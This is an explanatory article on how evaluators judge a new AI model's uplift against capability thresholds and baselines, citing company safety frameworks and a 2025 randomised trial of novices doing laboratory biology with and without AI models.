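# Capability Gains and Capability Thresholds: Judging How Much a New AI Model Adds and How Dangerous It Is

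## What is the difference between how much a model adds and how capable it is?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how far an AI model can help with, or do by itself, work that could cause mass harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research that moves too fast for humans to oversee. AI developers run them before releasing a new model, and outside groups sometimes run their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign of danger. If the results leave doubt, it can run slower studies with human experts or in a laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings and with the best supporting software they have, because a determined attacker would look for the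 same conditions. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models.

Evaluators can use the results to judge how much a model adds to what people could do without it, and whether its capability has reached a threshold that calls for stronger protection. A model can add a great deal while staying well below that threshold, or be above it and add almost nothing.

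### Terms and notation

Let p0 be the chance that a given kind of person, such as a novice, succeeds at a given task in a fixed amount of time without the model, and let p1 be the chance with it. The *baseline* is what the person can use without the model. It might be internet search only, the tools of some past year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model, and the choice matters a good deal.

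*Uplift* is how much better a person performs with the model than at a stated baseline. If the success rate is p0 at baseline and p1 with the model, the *absolute gain* is p1 − p0, in percentage points, and the *relative gain* is p1 / p0. Uplift trials also use other measures.

A *capability level* is what a model, or a person using it, can do at a given time, regardless of what was possible before. Here, that is p1. A *capability threshold* is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger *safeguards*: refusals, classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs), access controls, and protection of the model's weights against theft. T is the chance of success at the threshold. Measuring the gain means comparing p1 with p0, while judging whether the capability level has reached the threshold means comparing p1 with T.

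A single percentage for T is a simplification, because companies mostly describe their thresholds in words. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets one threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. Applying that threshold requires a judgment about how much help is significant.

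Two further terms concern harm instead of ability. *Absolute risk* is the overall probability and severity of harm with the model in the world. *Marginal risk* is the difference between that risk and the risk in a stated baseline.

### Two cases with the threshold at 20%

The numbers here are invented. In the first case, a novice succeeds 2% of the time with a search engine and 6% of the time with the new model. The relative gain is 3 and the absolute gain is 4 points, but the level of 6% is still 14 points below T. An evaluator could truthfully say that the model triples a novice's chances, and many readers would wrongly conclude that it had reached T.

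In the second case, the baseline is the developer's previous model, which scored 24%, and the new model scores 25%. The absolute gain is 1 point and the relative gain is about 1.04, but the level is 5 points above T. "No meaningful uplift over our previous model" would also be true here, but it would leave out that one attempt in four now succeeds.

Suppose a thousand people made the attempt in each case. In the first case, the model raises the number of successes from 20 to 60. In the second, a different model raises it from 240 to 250. The first model adds more successes (40 against 10), but the second case has more in total (250 against 60). Which case is worse depends on whether one is judging how many successes the model adds or how many there are once it is available.

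Unlike the level, the gain also depends on the baseline. If we compare the model in the second case with the search engine from the first, at 2%, instead of with the previous model, the gain rises from 1 point to 23, or a factor of 12.5, while the level stays at 25%. Two people can therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether a model "adds anything" because they chose different baselines.

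If a model is below a threshold of 20%, its absolute gain must be less than 20 points, but its relative gain has no upper limit. For example, a rise from 0.1% to 6% is sixtyfold but still leaves the model far below the threshold. If a model above the threshold gained only 1 point, the baseline was already 19% or higher. A small gain above the threshold therefore always means that what people already had was close to the threshold or past it.

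| | Level below T | Level above T |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain | Example: 6% to 7%. Did the tests bring out everything the model can do? | Example: 24% to 25%. Do the safeguards that this level calls for exist, on this model and on the earlier one? |
| Large gain | Example: 2% to 6%. How soon could a later model reach the line, and should work on safeguards start now? | Example: 2% to 25%. Which safeguards must be in place before anyone outside gets the model? |

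A rise from 2% to 6% counts as large in the table because it triples the chance of success, although it might seem small in percentage points. The decision is easier when a large gain comes with a high level of capability, or a small gain with a low one. Most of the argument is about cases where the two differ, such as 2% to 6%, a large gain to a low level, and 24% to 25%, a small gain at a higher level.

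### Why capability is not risk

A success rate in a test harms nobody. For harm to follow, someone has to want it, get past the safeguards, succeed at the task, and then get past whatever defences the rest of the world has, such as patched software or disease surveillance. A crude formula puts these together:

expected harmful events per year = N × [(1 − b) × p1 + b × p0] × (1 − d)

N is the number of people who try in a year, so it depends on both intent and the number of actors. Safeguards keep a share b of them from getting useful help, and these people fall back on the baseline. Outside defences stop a share d of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. A fuller version would also multiply by the severity of each event.

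Suppose ten people try each year, p0 is 2%, p1 is 25%, and defences stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The formula gives 1.25 harmful events a year if the model has no safeguards, 0.215 if safeguards deny its help to 90% of those who try, and 0.1 if the model doesn't exist. The first two figures assume the same capability level of 25%, but the risk differs by a factor of nearly six.

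This is why OpenAI can write that reducing risk doesn't generally require reducing capability. Its framework lists several ways to protect against malicious users: refusals that hold up against tricks, monitoring that catches people before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, and access only for users it has reason to trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also separates capability from risk. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that a dangerous capability marks the start of a period of heightened risk, in which closer assessment may be necessary, but does not guarantee a harmful outcome.

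Developers attach their thresholds to capability and not to risk itself. An earlier brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes capability as an indirect proxy for risk but recommends it as a compromise because developers can measure it now. The brief compares it with two alternatives. A limit on risk would be the most direct choice, but AI developers lack the long records and well-understood failures that aviation regulators use to set such limits, for instance a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

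### Why marginal risk is usually easier to estimate

The same shortage of records explains why evaluators so often talk about marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, and there is little evidence for calculating their probability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

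The formula shows why. A trial can estimate p0 and p1 by giving the model to one group and withholding it from another. Nobody has a good estimate of N, and the estimates of d are hardly better. But if there are a hundred attempts a year instead of the guessed ten, the risk with the safeguarded model rises from 0.215 events to 2.15, and the risk without the model rises from 0.1 to 1. The ratio is 2.15 in both cases, because N multiplies both risks and cancels.

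The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the error leaves only the ratio unchanged. The difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it, which is what marginal risk strictly means, still grows tenfold. An evaluator may learn that a model a little more than doubles the risk without knowing how large the risk was to begin with.

The cancelling also works only if the model does not change N or d, which is doubtful. Williams and colleagues discuss a company that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker ones. This could still increase risk, because attackers who could use the competitor's model might not have heard of it, might find it hard to switch, or might get more from the two models together than from either alone. The argument that the second model adds no risk is even weaker for accidents. Harm from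 bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second model that gives bad advice adds to the total even if it is no worse than the first.

A model can also add little risk when the total risk is large. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits the company to saying so when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. That seems the right rule, because readers who are told only how much risk a model adds can't tell whether the total is tolerable.

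### The if-then form of safety frameworks

A safety framework is an AI developer's published plan for handling severe risks. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number had more than doubled that year. Nearly all the procedures in these documents depend on a conditional promise. Anthropic (2026), a post about the third version of the company's policy, describes the principle behind the 2023 original: if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the developer must introduce a stricter set of safeguards.

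To set a threshold, OpenAI first works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from a capability to severe harm. Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI then sets the threshold at the capability that would open the path and attaches safeguards to it. The lower of the two grades, High, covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route, with no ready precedent. For that grade the promise covers development as well as release, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

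A developer can therefore still release a model that has crossed a capability threshold if its safeguards are adequate. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a second threshold. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the developer judges whether the model, together with its safeguards, is acceptable to release or to train further. Similarly, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds, or if it was above one and the required safeguards were in place.

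Under its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not supply the required safeguards, as GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2026 policy keeps a table of thresholds and safeguards, but separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to deliver whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the second group unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

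It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick biological tests it can run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. OpenAI has also acted before it was certain. In June 2025, with its models approaching the High threshold for biology, it set out the steps it was taking to strengthen safeguards and expand testing. In August 2026, it reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that evidence as one reason for stronger monitoring and containment during training. The definitions of High and Critical above date from April 2025, and *OpenAI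 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

Real thresholds don't always separate level from gain as clearly as p1 and T suggest. OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021. In its threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both thresholds include a baseline, and an evaluator has to know what it is to judge whether a measured level is above or below the threshold.

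## What should a new model be compared with?

OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to judge how much the model helps a novice make a known biological weapon. Other developers compare their models with search engines, free models or whatever a competitor has released. Each comparison measures something different, so a developer has to know what it wants to find out before it picks a baseline.

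### Six possible baselines

The broadest comparison is with a world that has no AI models, which shows how much AI helps a person in total. A trial can approximate that world by giving one group only a search engine, but nobody can run a trial on the number of attacks in a year. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates each step of a scenario without language models, using past frequencies, incident reports and case studies, and an expert reviews the result. It then estimates each step with the models included, and the difference is the marginal risk. Loss of control over an AI system has no such baseline because the risk didn't exist before AI systems did, so all of it counts as marginal risk.

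A fixed baseline consists of what was available in a chosen year. It shows how much people's abilities have changed since then. Results for different models stay comparable because the baseline doesn't change when a new model comes out. A difference of two years can matter a good deal. For example, a 2023 baseline includes ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, but a 2021 baseline doesn't.

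Developers compare a new model with their own previous model for a narrower purpose, to decide whether earlier test results still apply. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic ran its full set of tests if a new model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one it had fully tested, or if six months of improvements in technique had accumulated. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.) Otherwise no further testing was necessary. Because the reference point was the last fully tested model, not the last release, a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new round of tests.

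A competitor's model is the right baseline for judging whether withholding the new model would make a difference. But the competitor's model helps attackers only if they can get past its safeguards. Suppose it scores 26% in tests where it doesn't refuse requests. If its safeguards reliably stop attackers, those attackers have only the tools they had before, so the 26% should count toward the baseline only to the extent that the safeguards fail.

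Freely downloadable models mostly avoid this complication, because anyone with a copy can remove the refusals and nobody can take the copy back. They show what a determined person can do regardless of what the developers of closed models decide.

Both comparisons with other companies' models have critics. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests standard tools such as internet search as the baseline. It rejects a comparison with every other available model, because widely distributed models without sufficient safeguards can already cause significant harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a baseline of "current AI systems" is ambiguous. It might include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors, and perhaps even systems that competitors will probably release soon. If it includes those future systems, each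 company could justify its own reckless behaviour partly by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

Evaluators can also give a model and unaided people the same task. This shows whether the model could stand in for an expert whom an attacker would otherwise have to recruit, but it doesn't measure uplift, because the model works alone. The human baseline in these comparisons is often weak. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines in model evaluations and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure the difference between people and models robustly.

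### How one model's gain changes with the baseline

As in the earlier example, a novice using the model succeeds 25% of the time, and the threshold is 20%. The baseline figures are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Baseline | Success rate at baseline | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a search engine, no AI | 2% | +23 points | 12.5 |
| Novice with the tools of 2023 | 5% | +20 points | 5 |
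| Novice with the best downloadable model | 16% | +9 points | 1.56 |
| Novice with the developer's previous model | 24% | +1 point | 1.04 |
| Novice with a competitor's model, safeguards off | 26% | −1 point | 0.96 |
| Trained expert without AI | 40% | −15 points | 0.63 |

Depending on the comparison, a developer could truthfully report that this model makes novices more than twelve times as likely to succeed, or that it is slightly less helpful than a competitor's product.

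The ratio is more sensitive to small errors than the absolute gain is. If the true rate with a search engine were 1% instead of 2%, a difference a small trial could easily miss, the ratio would double to 25 while the absolute gain would rise by only one percentage point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms for a different reason: a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

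### Fixed and moving baselines

Most of the disagreement is over whether the baseline should include available AI models. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call a baseline without modern AI systems "pre-AI" and one that includes the available models that enable the most risk "post-AI". They use "pre-AI" loosely, since their example is the technology of 2023. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make each model look safe compared with its predecessors while the total risk became unacceptable.

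Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. Stating the baseline would take almost no effort. If a developer also published the success rates behind a claimed gain, readers could work out the gain over any other baseline whose success rate they knew. Preparing to reduce aggregate risk is much harder, because someone has to recognise when that risk has become unacceptable.

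The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report considers much the same choice. A developer can set a static standard at one date and never adjust it, or assess what each model adds to what is already possible at the time. According to the Forum, a static standard is consistent and gives a clear benchmark. But it could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, and developers might not be able to maintain it without industry-wide or international standards. It also ignores changes in real threats, some of which have nothing to do with AI. A marginal assessment can respond to those changes, but the Forum warns of risk creep and the possibility that one irresponsible release shifts the baseline for everyone else.

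The objections about competitors and missing standards concern how acting on a result affects a company, and they don't show that the measurement is wrong. A developer could measure its model against a 2023 baseline and consider competitors later, when it decides which safeguards to require. By the Forum's account, Anthropic's policy at the time worked roughly this way, with a fixed 2023 baseline for the assessment before safeguards and a separate provision for reconsidering those safeguards if a competitor did without them.

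The objection about changing threats raises a real measurement problem. If attackers now have better conventional hacking software than in 2021, a comparison with 2021 will include some of the improvement from that software in the AI model's measured effect.

The Forum left the question open but described one possible approach, in which developers commit to safety standards as stringent as the current industry baseline and share enough information about their safeguards to make that workable. Williams and colleagues mention in a note that European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Such a rule works well if the state of the art is already safe, but it gives much less protection if the best available models already need strong safeguards.

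Developers have not settled on a common practice since then. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists their inconsistent use of baselines as an unsolved problem in the field.

### What company frameworks use as a baseline

OpenAI uses 2021 at two points in its April 2025 framework. It tracks a category of risk only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at the same scale, by the same kind of actor or for the same cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. It gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. The High threshold for biology uses the same year. (OpenAI's threshold for AI research uses 2024 instead.)

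OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for Californian and EU rules, repeats the 2021 comparison in the second of its three tiers for biological and other weapons. OpenAI gives no year in the first tier, which covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its main framework in August 2026, so the 2021 date may change.

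In May 2025, Anthropic measured what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic dropped that comparison from its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons in version 3.4 of its policy, in force from July 8, 2026. It now asks only whether the model's help is significant.

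The year 2023 still appears in a footnote to the current policy's threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" refers, for example, to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For known weapons, a reader of the policy can't tell whether help must be significant compared with the resources available in 2023 or with those available in 2026, which include Anthropic's own earlier models.

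Meta's framework of February 2025 also refers to "net new" outcomes, and OpenAI acknowledges it as a partial source for its own criteria. But the two companies use different baselines. OpenAI leaves out frontier AI, while Meta, according to the Forum, includes other companies' frontier models. Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if two equally dangerous models were released on the same day, neither would reach the critical threshold, because the scenario could occur with the other. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

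In its first framework, Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over currently available tools and information, specifically including open-weights models, which are free to download. In its own first framework, published the same month, Amazon looks for "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search. Amazon doesn't say whether another company's chatbot counts as an existing tool.

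| Company | Key wording | Baseline | Fixed or moving | Date of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed | April 2025; under revision in August 2026 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" | None stated; previously online resources of 2023 | Unclear, previously fixed | July 2026 |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute" | World-leading specialists, in a world with the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed | July 2026 |
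| Meta | "uniquely enable" | Existing tools, including other frontier models | Moving | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | "marginal capability uplift" | Current tools, including open-weights models | Moving | February 2025 |
| Amazon | "material uplift" | Public research and existing tools | Moving | February 2025 |

Every one of these definitions involves a comparison, stated or implied. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists nine thresholds for cyberattacks from seven companies, using the 2025 frameworks for Microsoft and Amazon. Seven of the nine also contain a comparison, such as Google's "sufficient uplift", OpenAI's "existing bottlenecks" or, in the AI company Magic's policy, a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. Only Amazon's states what the comparison is with. Meta's thresholds, which the paper lists separately, require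 some attacks to cost significantly less than the same services on the black market, so the baseline is a price that can rise or fall.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity depends on what the model can do, regardless of what anyone could do before. One way for a model to reach it is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and to develop working attacks on them, with no human intervention.

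When a threshold is defined as a gain over a baseline, the baseline does the most harm if it moves. Suppose a company requires stronger safeguards once a model adds 18 percentage points to a novice's chance of success. With a baseline fixed at 2%, the threshold is 20% for every later model, so the rule effectively sets a fixed level. If the baseline is instead the novice's chance of success with the best model available, say 24%, the threshold rises to 42%, and each stronger release raises it further.

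### Measuring against a year that has passed

A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from shifting, but it becomes harder to measure as the baseline year gets further away. Anthropic said in 2025 that its comparison with 2023 was "hard to make in practice" and that it included the comparison to clarify what the threshold meant.

A trial today would need a control group limited to the tools of 2021. Search engines now show AI-written answers above their results, and AI models have written some of the pages underneath. People who use a chatbot every day may open one out of habit. Even participants who follow the rules bring knowledge and ways of working that they picked up with AI help.

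Suppose a fifth of the control group uses AI and succeeds 24% of the time, while the rest succeed 2% of the time. The measured baseline is then 6.4% instead of 2%. If people using the new model still succeed 25% of the time, the absolute gain falls from 23 percentage points to 18.6, and the relative gain falls from 12.5 times the baseline to 3.9 times. The trial understates how much the model adds to the tools of 2021 because part of the control group used AI too.

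Evaluators can block AI services, switch off the AI features of search engines and check recordings of participants' screens. The baseline is then today's tools without AI, which differ from the tools of 2021. For some purposes this baseline is better, because improvements unrelated to AI help both groups and so don't count as part of the model's gain. These measures can't remove what participants have already learned from AI.

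Evaluators could also reuse the control group from an older trial of the same task, if one exists. The two groups would then differ in more than their access to the model, because they would be different people working in different years, perhaps under different instructions.

Where there is no suitable trial, evaluators have to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* does this from historical records and expert review. To check the review, the researchers sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. A check with one reviewer and three altered figures is too small to establish much about expert estimates in general.

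An imprecise baseline matters less when the model's level is high. If a novice's chance of success with the tools of 2021 was somewhere between 1% and 4%, a model that raises it to 25% adds between 21 and 24 percentage points, which passes a threshold of 18 points either way. The relative gain is much less certain, ranging from about 6 times to 25 times. Evaluators who know only that the old baseline was low can therefore still use it, as long as they report the gain in percentage points.

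## How is uplift measured, and what have the trials found?

A randomised trial measures the baseline instead of estimating it. Researchers randomly divide similar people into two groups, give one group the model, set both groups the same task and compare how many succeed. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers use "uplift" mainly for gains in ability that might create or amplify a risk, while human performance researchers use it for any measurable improvement. Two trials that report uplift can therefore have measured quite different things, so the details of their design matter.

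### The steps of a trial

Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The trial tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes each step.

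The researchers recruited 153 adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so "novice" in this trial means something like a science student who is new to laboratory work. A trial with people who left school at sixteen, or with trained microbiologists, would measure different values of p0 and p1.

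An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and 76 to a group with only the internet. These groups are the trial's two *arms*. Random assignment spreads talent, motivation and other traits across both arms, including traits that nobody recorded. Any later difference between the arms must then come from the models or from luck, and statistics can estimate how large a difference luck alone would plausibly produce.

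All participants took a four-hour course in using AI models before the assignment and worked on laptops and phones that Active Site supplied. In the internet arm, software blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines, so the baseline was the internet of 2025 without AI. The other arm had the same internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four people in the internet arm later reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

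Nobody can run such a trial on a real weapon, so the task has to be a harmless stand-in. Active Site set five tasks, ranging from measuring small volumes accurately to producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

The researchers also registered their main outcome before the study began, which prevented them from trying several comparisons later and presenting whichever looked best. This outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers labelled samples with codes and mixed them before grading so that graders could not favour one arm. They did relax the criterion for virus production after the study ended, but before they knew who had been in which arm.

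Active Site included everyone it had randomised in the analysis, and counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. Excluding them could have made the two arms no longer comparable, because people who struggle might give up more readily in one arm than in the other.

### Differences, ratios and odds

The same two success rates give both the absolute gain and the relative gain. The relative gain, p1 / p0, can't exceed 1 / p0, because p1 can't exceed 100%. If the control group succeeds 25% of the time, the highest possible ratio is 4. At a baseline of 50% it is 2, and at 2% it is 50.

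The ceiling matters if a developer uses a ratio as its danger sign, such as a fivefold improvement in the success rate. If the control group succeeds 25% of the time, the improvement can't exceed fourfold, even if every participant using the model succeeds. If the control group succeeds 2% of the time, a model that raises the rate to 10% reaches the threshold. An easy task can therefore make a very capable model look safe.

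Researchers often report a third measure, the *odds ratio*. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so a 25% chance means odds of one to three. An odds ratio has no ceiling, which makes it convenient in statistical models, but it is easy to misread. When success rises from 2% to 6%, the relative gain is 3 and the odds ratio is 3.1. When success rises from 25% to 75%, the relative gain is still 3 but the odds ratio is 9, so reading it as "nine times as likely to succeed" overstates the relative gain by a factor of three.

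### How many participants a trial needs

If each arm has ten people and the true success rates are 5% and 15%, the likeliest result is no success or one success in either arm, which tells us almost nothing. The number needed in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, when the model makes none. The 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real, which statisticians call 80% *power*. For success rates of 5% and 15%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.175 / 0.01, or about 137 people per arm.

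| p0 | p1 | Absolute gain | Relative gain | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 23 points | 12.5 | about 31 |
| 5% | 15% | 10 points | 3 | about 137 |
| 25% | 35% | 10 points | 1.4 | about 326 |
| 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3 | about 373 |
| 24% | 25% | 1 point | 1.04 | about 29,000 |

The formula is rough when successes are rare, but it reliably shows that the number of participants needed depends mostly on the absolute gain. That number grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting half the gain takes roughly four times as many people. Detecting a tripling of the success rate from 2% to 6% takes nearly three times as many people as detecting a tripling from 5% to 15%.

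As the last row shows, comparing a new model with its slightly weaker predecessor would take tens of thousands of participants, which is too many for a laboratory trial. A trial with a hundred people is so small that it is almost certain to find "no significant uplift over the previous model", so that result shows very little about the models.

Active Site expected a large effect. Based on pilot work, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the model arm would complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power in a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and so needs fewer people than a two-sided test. Both assumed rates turned out to be far too high.

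### What the Active Site trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The absolute gain was −1.4 points, and the relative gain was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the model arm would have put it ahead.

We can also calculate a rough 95% interval for the absolute gain, which was −1.4 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of p1(1 − p1)/77 + p0(1 − p0)/76, or about 3.8 points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives an interval from about −9 to +6 points. A method better suited to small counts widens it slightly, to between −10 and +7.

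The interval excludes an effect as large as many people had feared. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and took part in the trial, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger gain that a future trial might find. A gain of that size is well outside the interval. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* likewise claims "some confidence" that the models had no large effect on the core tasks.

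But the trial doesn't establish that the models gave no help. It can't exclude a gain of 6 percentage points, which would nearly double the success rate, from 6.6% to about 12.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a success rate of roughly 12% in the model arm.

The trial provides better evidence about the level than about the gain. With 4 successes in 77 attempts, the 95% interval for p1 runs from about 2% to 13%. If the threshold for this task were 20%, as in the invented examples above, these novices with these models would fall below it, even though the trial doesn't show whether the models helped them at all.

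Experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, had forecast success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Both forecasts were too high, but the one for the group with models was off by much more. METR reports that the surprise led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

The results on individual tasks look better for the models. In the model arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet arm, and they did so about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. If the models had no effect, luck alone would produce a lead at least that large in about 6% of trials. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and luck is a less likely explanation for that gap. The second comparison should be read with some caution, because attendance came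 after random assignment and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that access to AI makes success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helps at all. For the three core tasks as a sequence, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced few successes, so its result is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as confirmed. The ceiling applies here too, since over half of the internet arm grew the cells and no AI model could have raised the success rate on that task more than 1.8-fold.

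They also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model arm was ahead at 21 of them. The exception was completing the DNA-assembly task, which more of the internet arm did.

These figures may not carry over to a real attempt, because the conditions were different. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials, separating the tasks from each other and simplifying parts of them. But participants could not ask anyone for help, study at home or continue past eight weeks, which made it harder. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case.

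The participants' skill with AI also matters. Four in ten people in the model arm never uploaded an image, although images can help a model identify what went wrong in an experiment. But the people who used the models most were no better at growing cells than the rest. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the model arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped.

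### Wrong advice or unpractised hands?

The result had two main explanations. One was that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain by practice and can't easily get from text. If so, better models might not help novices much. The other was that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice, and later models could do better. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, leaned towards the second when he told the Hindustan Times, in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

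In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND, an American research institute, published a reanalysis that tests these explanations on one task, DNA assembly. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examines the model arm's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock list and a suitable method for joining them. Both decisions need only a computer, so one would expect a model to be most useful here.

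Choosing the right materials was harder than the original analysis suggested. Of the 60 people in the model arm who requested any, that analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded, which seemed to point to a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested other pieces as well, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks for what each person had used in the last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and that four others had chosen the right pieces but the wrong method.

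| Stage in the DNA-assembly task | People | Share of the previous stage | Share of the whole arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model arm | 77 | | 100% |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% | 78% |
| Used the right pieces | 33 | 55% | 43% |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 88% | 38% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% | 16% |

On the original count, 12 of the 56 people with the right materials succeeded (21%). On the new count, 12 of the 29 people with the right plan succeeded (41%). The practical work was still hard, since most people with the right plan failed. But of all 60 people, more failed because they chose the wrong pieces or method (31) than because of the practical work (17).

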